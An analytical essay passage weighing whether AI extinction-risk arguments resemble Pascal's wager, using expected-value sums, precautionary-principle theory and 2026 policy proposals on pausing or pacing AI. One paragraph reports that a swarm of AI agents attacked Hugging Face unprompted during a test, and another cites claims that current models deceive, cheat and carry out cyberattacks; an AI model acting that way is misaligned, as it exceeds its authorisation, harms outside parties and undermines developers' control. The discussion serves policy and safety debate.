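In *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the transcript of a debate speech, a neural network researcher says that belief in an existential risk from AI "suffers the same flaw" as the wager because it neglects how unlikely the outcome is. The speaker compares extinction by AI to death at the hands of superintelligent aliens, which would also be terrible. Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, makes a similar complaint in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. Cohen calls the case for doom "rank speculation" and, in a version of the many-religions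 objection, says that opposite stories are just as plausible, such as one in which AI will bring about utopia and people should build it as soon as possible.

Yudkowsky's reply to such comparisons is that Pascal's wager is defined by low probabilities, not by large payoffs. Nobody thinks a family is falling for Pascal's wager when it buys insurance against a house fire that would ruin it. Lewis (2022), in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, applies the point to AI. He writes that most people who work on AI safety don't think the danger is remote, and that worries about Pascal are unlikely to apply to efforts to reduce a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred.

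A commenter who quoted Yudkowsky's capitalized words disagreed with him, arguing that when the reward is finite, the wager works only if the probability is high enough. The victim's mistake may therefore be to start with a probability that is much too high. On this view, a person could commit Pascal's error while sincerely reporting a chance of ten percent. But that is an objection to the argument's first premise, and a critic who makes it needs reasons for a lower number. The comparison with the wager fails if the probability really is about ten percent, and it is unnecessary if the debater is right that the probability is negligible, because the argument then fails anyway.

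### The change that an action makes

Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid has a 50 percent chance of ending civilization next year, and a stranger offers to deflect it with his mind for five dollars. The danger is very large, but the offer is still a Pascal's mugging because paying him would almost certainly change nothing.

Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, therefore thinks that the usual reply to the charge misses the point. What matters for a decision is the probability that the action averts the catastrophe. If the risk is p₀ without the action and p₁ with it, and N people are exposed, then:

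expected lives saved = (p₀ − p₁) × N

Lowering the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent saves as many expected lives as lowering it from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Thornley also rejects the charge that the argument is a Pascal's wager, because he thinks one person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe "isn't that small".

The eight million expected lives in Timothy Gowers's example likewise come from cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Gowers agreed to advise the institute on AI safety partly because he didn't know how worried he should be. He reports that its founder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term.

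A one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction isn't tiny, but Gowers assumed that figure for illustration and didn't estimate it. If 1,000 mathematicians together reduced the risk by that much, each would save about 8,200 expected lives on average, through a one-in-a-million reduction, which would still be an extraordinary career. If all 1,000 together reduced the risk by only one in a billion, they would save about eight expected lives in total, and most of them could do more good as nurses.

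Cohen's objection also matters here, because an action meant to reduce the risk might increase it. Safety research could make AI systems more useful and so speed up the race to build them, for instance. Suppose a project has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount:

0.55 × 0.1 − 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.01 percentage points

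The project still saves 820,000 expected lives, a tenth of the original figure. If the two chances were equal, it would save none. Uncertainty about whether an action helps or harms can therefore weaken the case for it, even when everyone agrees that the risk is large.

### Voting, seat belts and donations

People often act on very small probabilities without feeling that anyone has mugged them. Wiblin (2015), in *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, compares work on AI safety to voting, since a single vote has a low but real chance of deciding an election. Suppose the chance is one in ten million, the country has 330 million people, and the better candidate would be worth $100 to each of them. The expected benefit of the vote is:

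(1/10,000,000) × 330,000,000 × $100 = $3,300

That seems a good return on an hour in line, although the voter will almost certainly change nothing.

Seat belts are the other common example. According to the essay *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill point out that driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million chance of death, and nobody considers it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Lewis also draws his line at one in a million. He argues that people routinely insure against risks of that size or take precautions against them, so a risk at least that likely shouldn't raise worries about Pascal's wager. By contrast, he says, most people would hesitate to act on a chance of one in 10²⁰, however much was at stake.

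The comparison with seat belts has a weakness, because buckling up takes almost no effort, while Pascal's mugger is disturbing because he can demand any sacrifice. A reader of Thornley's post raised the same difficulty by asking how large a person's chance of making a difference should be before it justifies devoting a career to the problem. Accepting a small inconvenience for a one-in-a-million chance doesn't commit anyone to giving up their profession for it.

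Another difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that anyone can make a risk look negligible by dividing an action into smaller parts. The chance of dying while driving a single mile is about one in 500 million. A driver who ignored all risks that small would never wear a seat belt, even though the chance of dying in a car crash over a lifetime is about one in a hundred. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* concludes that people should judge such choices together, as a policy, and extends this to donations. Ten dollars for AI safety may do almost nothing alone, but it could be part of a worldwide effort that noticeably reduces the risk.

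A commenter accepted this reasoning for seat belts but doubted it for donations. The commenter's reason was that a driver who skips the belt today will probably skip it tomorrow for the same reason, whereas one donor has little influence over what everyone else gives. This is right about donors, so anyone choosing a career or a donation should ask what their own contribution is likely to change. But the moderate-probability argument mostly concerns governments and AI companies, whose decisions can change the risk by much more than one person's can.

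Ordinary cost comparisons also work with small probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill conservatively estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower existential risk by about one in 100,000. Counting only people now alive, that would save an expected 82,000 lives at about $12,000 each. If insecticide-treated bed nets save a life for $4,000, as the essay on fanaticism assumes, the same money would save 250,000 people from malaria. On these figures, a donor who cared only about people now alive should buy bed nets. An American regulator willing to spend millions of dollars to prevent one death would still consider the safety spending a bargain, since it costs about $300,000 per expected life saved even if only American lives count.

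### A case without astronomical stakes

Pascal's mugger needs enormous stakes to make up for a tiny probability. Economists who argue for reducing the risk from AI don't need stakes that large, because they value the lives of people now alive at the prices governments already use.

Charles Jones, who had earlier weighed the risk of AI against faster economic growth, later asked how much to spend on safety if companies are going to build advanced AI anyway. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of $10 million per statistical life and a one percent risk of death:

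0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person

That is more than annual economic output per American, about $85,000. If the danger were ten or twenty years away, people could spread the cost over time. Jones suggests that 5 to 10 percent of income a year might then be appropriate, depending on how well the spending worked. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost economic activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

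The same multiplication for a ten percent risk gives $1 million per person, or nearly twelve years of output. Almost nobody could pay that. The calculation fails because economists derive the value of a statistical life from much smaller risks, often around one in 10,000. At $10 million per life, removing a risk that small is worth $1,000, which a typical American can pay by giving up things they will hardly miss. Multiplying by 1,000 assumes that the last of a thousand such payments would hurt no more than the first. But people who had given up their luxuries would have to give up necessities, and most would run out of money before the last payment.

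Jones's full model corrects for this by making each further dollar more painful to give up. It also assumes that money can remove only part of the risk. In the baseline case, half of the risk is beyond the reach of any spending, and each year's worth of GDP removes half of what remains of the other half. If δ₀ is the original risk and z is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

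δ = δ₀ × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ᶻ)

For a one percent risk that arrives in ten years, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until then. He also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions and risks between 0 and 2 percent. In 65 percent of them, the best policy was to spend at least 1 percent of GDP a year, and in about a third it was to spend nothing, usually because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average recommendation rose from 8.1 to 20.7 percent of GDP. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

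Comparing costs and benefits in dollars suggests that the recommended spending is too high. In the baseline case of the March 2025 version, ten years of spending costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. The model appears to include the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. When all ten years of costs are included, the baseline equations give a recommended spending level of zero for a one percent risk and 15.8 percent of GDP for a ten percent risk.

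The simulations appear to have the same problem, but Jones's more modest conclusion doesn't depend on them. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $8,500, which is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. If the risk is one percent, the spending has to remove about a twelfth of it, which is more than Jones's baseline assumptions allow, but if the risk is ten percent, removing less than a hundredth is enough. Someone who believes the ten percent figure can therefore justify a large safety budget even if they are quite pessimistic about what the money can achieve.

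Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion with the ordinary methods of American cost-benefit analysis. They propose a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least five billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population of up to nine billion, each person's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9, so the expected number of American lives saved is:

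0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000

These lives are worth about $1.27 trillion if each is valued at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range. Shulman and Thornley then discount the total by 7 percent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The package would pay for itself even if it lowered the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points.

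The weak point is the assumption about effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match what is known about this one, and they find it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. Little evidence supports this judgment. The package also has little to do with AI in particular, since most of the money would go to biological defenses and no more than about $10 billion to AI safety and governance.

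Shulman and Thornley leave out future generations because they think the usual longtermist argument "overshoots." If the loss of all future people is overwhelmingly bad, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might build sealed underground colonies or cut pensions and medical care to pay for safety. Voters wouldn't tolerate such a policy, but they might accept one that values their own lives consistently.

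### What happens as the probability falls

If we count only present lives, the case for action weakens proportionally as the risk falls. The last column of this table shows the value of eliminating the risk entirely, at $10 million per life, although at a ten percent risk the total is more than people could pay.

| Risk of extinction | Expected deaths | Value of removing it, per American |
|---|---|---|
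| 10% | 820 million | $1 million |
| 1% | 82 million | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,200 | $10 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 1 cent |

The argument is weaker but recognizable if the risk is one percent. Most people would still refuse to board the plane, and removing the risk would be worth more than a year's income to the average American.

A risk of one in 1,000 is lower than even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction. Eliminating it would be worth about $3.3 trillion to the United States, so the case for research and inexpensive safeguards is still strong. The case for a halt mostly disappears, at least if only people alive today count. In Bostrom's simplest model of the benefits, a risk this small would be worth taking for an AI system that extended everyone's life by about two weeks.

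If the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, removing the risk is worth about $3.3 million to the whole country. A government might do no more than pay a few scientists to study the question, as Brookhaven did before it opened its collider. Even at odds this low, the calculation doesn't justify absurd measures, because the possible loss is limited by the number of people alive. In Pascal's mugging there is no such limit, since the mugger can always name a larger number.

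The problem returns when we count future generations. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that 10²⁴ people could live in the future, so a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them is an expected loss of 10¹⁵ lives. If $4,000 can save a life with bed nets, an expected-value calculation favors spending it on AI safety whenever that lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 10²⁴. No evidence could show that a donation had an effect that small, or even that it lowered the risk rather than raising it. A person who follows this calculation is in nearly the same position as Pascal with the mugger.

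### Where philosophers begin to disagree

One response to Pascal's mugging is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues for this in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the idea in the eighteenth century as an answer to the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected payout that nobody would pay much to play.

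It is hard to say which probabilities are small enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, tell the story of a dying person to whom God gives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that is good for ten years and works with a probability of 99.9 percent. Each later trade again multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by a thousandth of its value. After 50,000 trades, the chance that the ticket works is:

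0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ < 1/10²¹

The person dies that night. Every trade looked like an improvement, yet nobody would have exchanged the first ticket for the last.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, meaning that it favors giving up any certain good for a minuscule chance of a sufficiently large one. It may be timid, meaning that it sometimes favors passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny drop in probability. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Monton's view is timid because it sets a probability cutoff, and nothing about probability makes any particular cutoff a natural choice.

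In a 2022 article, Hayden Wilkinson defends the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates it with a choice between a certain utopia and a tiny chance of something better. According to fanaticism, however small that chance is, some possible world would be good enough to make it preferable. Wilkinson argues that people who reject this must either let minuscule differences in probability reverse their choices, or rank gambles differently when every payoff grows by the same factor. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people could discount probabilities gradually more as they get smaller, which avoids a sudden change at a threshold. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* argues on more practical grounds for ignoring some possibilities, because evidence is usually too coarse to distinguish one extremely small probability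 from another.

The moderate-probability argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is settled. In the devil's story, the ticket still has a ten percent chance of working after about 2,300 trades and a one-in-a-million chance after about 13,800, so most of the trades take place at probabilities far below those in the argument. Someone can also agree that a ten percent risk warrants action without being led step by step to absurd sacrifices for a one-in-a-billion risk. The devil keeps people trading by multiplying the prize, but the stakes in the argument are the people now alive, and their number stays the same as the estimated risk falls.

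People who ignore tiny probabilities may still have reason to work on AI risk. A summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* distinguishes two excuses for neglecting existential risk, that the risk is too small and that no one's actions are likely enough to affect it. Kosonen rejects both. Someone who believes the risk is ten percent cannot use the first. The second is more plausible for a ten-dollar donation than for a law that binds every AI company.

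### "Even a tiny risk"

Speakers sometimes add that even a tiny risk of extinction would be unacceptable, which opens the argument to a fair comparison with Pascal's wager. They mean to strengthen the argument, and they sound more careful because they no longer seem to rely on a disputed figure. But the argument now relies almost entirely on the size of the loss, when before it also relied on the risk being substantial.

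Saying that any risk is too high also makes evidence less relevant. No test can ever be good enough, because no engineer can prove that a new technology has zero chance of causing a disaster. If the objection is only that ten percent is too high, a better survey, a new control technique or a run of successful tests could show that the risk has fallen far enough to continue. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people can reason fairly well about chances of one in 100, and with practice about one in 10,000, but that at one in a billion they are more likely to confuse themselves than to learn anything.

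Refusing to build AI could also carry a tiny risk of extinction, because other dangers such as pandemics would remain. A rule against any risk of extinction, however small, would therefore forbid both building AI and refusing to build it. Someone who says that even a one percent risk would be too high avoids this problem, because they can compare that one percent with the risk of going without AI.

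## How much precaution does it justify, and where does it stop?

Someone can agree that a ten percent risk is too high and still object that the argument would forbid too much. Research on dangerous viruses, gene editing and attempts to contact alien civilizations all have some conceivable path to catastrophe. If that is enough to forbid AI, it seems to forbid them too. The argument also includes no level of risk low enough to accept. Someone who rejects ten percent may also reject one percent and then one in a thousand, so an AI company would never know what it had to achieve before it could proceed.

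Lawyers and philosophers know this objection from debates about the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which protection against a harm should not be withheld just because the harm is unproven. The objection is fair to some versions, which set no limit on precaution, but others specify fairly exactly when precaution makes sense.

### Weak and strong precaution

At the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This is a weak precautionary principle because it still lets officials decide whether a measure is worthwhile. Ten years earlier, the UN General Assembly had adopted a much stronger rule in its World Charter for Nature, which said an activity should not proceed if its potential adverse effects are not fully understood. That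 rule would forbid almost anything new if it were applied to technology in general.

The Rio version is enough to support the weaker conclusion about AI, that safeguards are needed. The stronger conclusion, that there should be a halt until the risk has fallen, goes further than Rio does. But it doesn't depend on the charter's rule, because it starts from an estimate that the danger is substantial.

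That difference matters only if speakers mean the number literally. Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory, ten percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone using it that way roughly means they can't rule out a catastrophe. If they then demand a halt, they are relying on a strong precautionary principle after all.

### Risks on both sides

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong principle forbids every option, because inaction has risks too. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market for more tests protects some patients from side effects and leaves others untreated. The strong principle forbids both approving the drug and delaying it, since either might do harm. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only the dangers that come easily to mind.

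Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would speed up medicine, halting it would mean that other families lose people in the same way.

Sunstein's objection defeats the strong principle, but it doesn't show that the risks of going ahead and holding back are equal. People who use it against the stronger conclusion still have to name a danger in holding back that is comparable to a ten percent chance of existential catastrophe. Lost cures could mean very many deaths. Bostrom's models show that this loss can outweigh the risk if only the present generation counts, but it would not end the species.

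The philosopher Neil Manson makes a related objection in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). He points out that any version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what people should do in response. If a version requires the harm to be catastrophic but accepts a bare possibility as evidence, it would also forbid the remedy, because nobody can rule out that the remedy might lead to catastrophe too. Manson compares this to the many-religions objection to Pascal's wager.

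Such a path isn't hard to find for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt progress toward superintelligence. The paper is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the technology. Under the treaty, countries would begin with diplomacy and sanctions against a rogue project and could escalate to "other means at their disposal". If those means included an attack on a nuclear-armed country's data centers, enforcing the halt could start a nuclear war.

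So to justify either choice, people need some evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, not just a conceivable path to one. The ten percent estimate, if sound, provides that evidence and distinguishes AI from most other technologies that could conceivably lead to disaster.

### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, tried to state when people should prepare for the worst case in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He starts with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for daily life it would be foolish, since the worst outcome of crossing a street is death. Building on the political philosopher John Rawls, Gardiner considers it reasonable when four conditions hold:

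- People lack reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes they can't accept.
- The threats they are considering are realistic.

Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but Gardiner's principle also requires that we lack reliable probabilities, which creates a difficulty for both sides. A supporter who trusts the ten percent figure has information about likelihood and should weigh the risk against the benefits, as Charles Jones does, instead of planning only for the worst. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such estimates are too unreliable for policy, so they have already accepted that this condition is met. To resist the principle, they have to argue that the threat isn't realistic or that the benefits matter too much to give up.

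The threat became harder to dispute in 2026. During a test that July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei thinks that more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, which might cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The attack is good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems, but much weaker evidence of a path to extinction, which would require systems that can do far more than break into computers.

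The condition about gains is the most doubtful, since people who are old, sick or poor may want much more than the cautious option guarantees.

The cautious option may also guarantee very little. Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes. If one country stops building AI while others continue, the worst outcome is still extinction, so Gardiner's principle gives no reason to prefer a lone halt. It favors a halt that reliably covers everyone, as long as enforcing it doesn't create a similar danger.

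### Limits on the remedy

In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein defends a limited precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. He argues that governments should pay close attention to disasters even when they are unlikely, count the full expected loss, and spend something extra for a margin of safety. But they must also consider what each measure costs and what new dangers it creates. A ten percent chance of existential catastrophe easily qualifies for attention under this principle, but it remains unclear which measures would justify their costs and risks.

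Sunstein also thinks that people who face an irreversible loss should give something up to keep their options open. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the think tank Institute for Progress, applies similar reasoning to AI. It recommends that the United States take "low-regret" steps now to prepare for a possible slowdown later, because such steps would do little harm if the risks prove overblown. It responds to an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government to help develop the tools to deliberately pace automated AI research.

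In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Steel also requires a precaution to be proportional, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it doesn't also forbid it. Efficiency requires people to choose the less costly of the consistent precautions.

The consistency requirement can be checked with numbers. Toby Ord's estimates for *The Precipice* include a one-in-ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century. His other estimates are one in 30 for engineered pandemics, one in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen, one in 50 for other human-made dangers and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Leaving out AI and the much smaller natural risks, the chance of a catastrophe over the century is:

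1 − (29/30)² × (49/50) × (999/1,000)³ ≈ 8.7%

That is about 0.09 percent a year. If superintelligence would have removed all these dangers, a ten-year halt leaves humanity exposed to a risk of about 0.9 percent, far below ten percent. A century-long ban leaves it exposed to 8.7 percent, only just below ten. A stricter rule that forbids any option with a risk above 1 percent would also forbid a halt longer than about 11 years.

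This calculation may overstate the benefit of going ahead, because AI might not remove the other dangers and could make engineered pandemics more likely. Ord's figures, like the ten percent, are personal judgments. Even so, a temporary halt passes Steel's consistency test much more easily than a permanent one. A supporter of a permanent ban has to explain why the other dangers wouldn't eventually become the larger threat.

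Steel's efficiency requirement is harder to apply. Outside audits cost far less than a ban, so anyone who wants a ban must argue that audits and other cheap measures would leave the risk too high. That claim depends on how hard AI is to control, and the ten percent figure alone doesn't support it.

### Certainty and insurance

Two earlier arguments from modest probabilities led to very different policies. The journalist Ron Suskind describes one in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001, American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said the government had to treat a one percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon as a certainty when responding. Suskind argues that this reasoning helped lead to the invasion of Iraq, where American inspectors later found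 no stockpiles of banned weapons.

Cheney had reason to take a one percent chance of nuclear terrorism seriously, since an attack could have killed hundreds of thousands of people. His mistake was to treat that chance as a certainty. If preventing a certain attack is worth a sum L, then removing a one percent chance of it is worth about 0.01 × L, plus a margin for safety. A government that makes this mistake may pay a hundred times too much. It also has little reason to find out more about the threat, because its response is the same at one percent as at ninety, and it is likely to ignore the risks of the response itself, which in Iraq included a long war.

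The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman made the other argument in *Climate Shock* (2015). They estimated that if greenhouse gases reached the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, there would be roughly a ten percent chance of eventual warming above 6°C. The number comes from uncertainty about climate sensitivity, S, which is the warming caused by each doubling of carbon dioxide from its preindustrial level of about 280 parts per million. For a concentration C:

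warming = S × log₂(C/280)

At 700 parts per million the logarithm is about 1.32, so warming passes 6°C if the sensitivity S is above about 4.5. Climate scientists at the time considered a sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5 likely, but they couldn't rule out higher values. Wagner and Weitzman turned this range into a probability distribution and found about an 11 percent chance of passing 6°C.

They compared action on climate to home insurance, which people buy against fires that are much less likely than one in ten. They recommended a carbon price of at least $40 a ton, not an immediate ban on fossil fuels. They could recommend a limited measure because the danger falls gradually as greenhouse gas concentrations fall. By their estimates, the chance of warming passing 6°C is about 3 percent at 550 parts per million and about 1 percent at 500. Governments can therefore compare the cost of each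 further cut with the risk it removes.

Wagner and Weitzman kept their estimate at ten percent, whereas Cheney treated his one percent as a certainty. Supporters of the moderate-probability argument can follow Wagner and Weitzman, but they face two difficulties. They have no equation for how much a year of delay or a new test would reduce the risk from AI. The comparison with insurance is also imperfect, because an insurer pays for a new house after a fire, while nobody could compensate humanity for extinction. That is a reason to spend more on prevention than an insurance buyer would, but it doesn't make the risk a certainty.

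### Responses from cheapest to most expensive

The main proposals range from research, which costs the least, to an indefinite ban, which costs the most. The more a proposal costs, the more additional claims its supporters must defend.

| Response | What people give up | What the argument must add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Money and scientists' time | Evidence that the research reduces the risk more than it speeds up AI |
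| Outside audits | Money, some secrecy and short delays | Independent auditors and a standard to test against |
| Conditional halts | Months or years, but only if a system crosses a limit | A limit and someone with the authority to enforce it |
| A slowdown | Some benefits, which arrive later | A use for the extra time and similar limits on rivals |
| An indefinite ban | Perhaps every benefit that needs superintelligence | Reasons why cheaper measures would fail, and worldwide enforcement |

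A risk much smaller than ten percent would be enough to justify research. As the spending estimates for such risks showed, the main question is whether the money spent on research achieves anything.

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic framework that would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, under a system that rates and assigns evaluators. Amodei also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, have had such access at Anthropic since mid-October 2026. They can check whether the company keeps its safety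 promises. But a company could keep inadequate promises and still be dangerous, so an audit also needs a standard set by someone outside the company.

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of conditional halts. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first limit would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behavior.

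OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports several weaknesses in this plan. Perplexity scores are difficult to compare between laboratories and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges. Outsiders can't verify the scores the company published, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do.

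### "An extra year or two"

In September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown. He says that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argues that current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now use the time well. If slowing down gave them "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, he believes it could greatly reduce the risk.

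He wants embedded evaluators at every leading company, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He isn't asking companies to halt training or technical progress. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices could make the risks very small, and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." This is a serious objection to the airplane analogy, where passengers can only board or stay behind. Amodei would have the engineers keep working on the plane. That is reasonable if their work makes the plane safe before takeoff.

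Amodei's plan is more specific about time than about safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work, and that an agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability thresholds and could block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Punto Informatico reports that the company waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in the law.

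Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, doubts that any of this would be enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness would make things much worse but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate." If he is right, an extra year or two would still end with the launch of a dangerous system.

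### How low is low enough?

A target makes this disagreement easier to see. Suppose the risk is ten percent now and falls by a fraction g each year that companies hold back. The time needed to reach a target risk T is:

t = ln(T/0.10) / ln(1 − g)

| Yearly fall in the risk | Years to reach 5% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 22 | 44 | 109 |
| 20% | 3.1 | 10 | 21 | 52 |
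| 50% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 17 |

Amodei's two years would bring the risk down from ten percent to 2.5 percent if safety work halved it every year, but only to 6.4 percent if it fell by a fifth each year. Someone who would accept 5 percent could support his plan on fairly optimistic assumptions. Someone who wants to meet the limits that regulators set for much smaller disasters would need decades, unless progress is very fast. Both can say that ten percent is unacceptable, and the argument doesn't establish which target is right.

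Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a halt that could last decades. They write that "A 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable" and that preventing superintelligence until people have dealt with the catastrophic risks is the only acceptable solution. To get from the first claim to the second, they need to show that nothing less drastic would work. Their main reason is that nobody, including the regulators who would license advanced AI, knows how to make it share human values. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but think it might not be enough.

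They also suggest conditions for ending the halt. Researchers would need a several-year record of solving problems in controlling AI, and experts would have to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue the work. These conditions are more practical than a numerical target, since no one can measure whether the risk has fallen to one percent. But someone must still decide whether the record is long enough and the agreement wide enough, and their treaty would give that power mainly to the United States and China.

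### The 2025 statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, organized a short statement that tens of thousands of people signed. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* records that the signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably.

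The statement therefore has a stopping point, unlike a demand for zero risk. It also covers only superintelligence, so it doesn't restrict other AI. But its conditions are vague, and it doesn't specify who would certify that they had been met. One could test for consensus by surveying researchers. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, about half of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent or more, so there was no consensus that the technology would be safe. A test might require nine in ten researchers to put the risk below 1 percent, though other supporters of the statement could reasonably ask for a stricter one.

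The public's consent is easier to measure. In the organizers' own polling, which Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64 percent of people agreed with the statement's position and 5 percent supported the status quo. Requiring public support also partly answers the complaint that a few companies are imposing the risk on everyone else. But the requirement doesn't specify which country's public must agree, or what happens if most people accept a danger that scientists still consider too high.

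### Sanders's permanent ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026. Their proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would bar any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty."

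The pause would end when the agency had rules and a process for reviewing models, whether or not anyone had found a way to control them. Similarly, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4214* (2026), a bill that Sanders introduced in March, would stop the construction of data centers until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI. If the new rules were weak, either halt could end while the risk was still ten percent.

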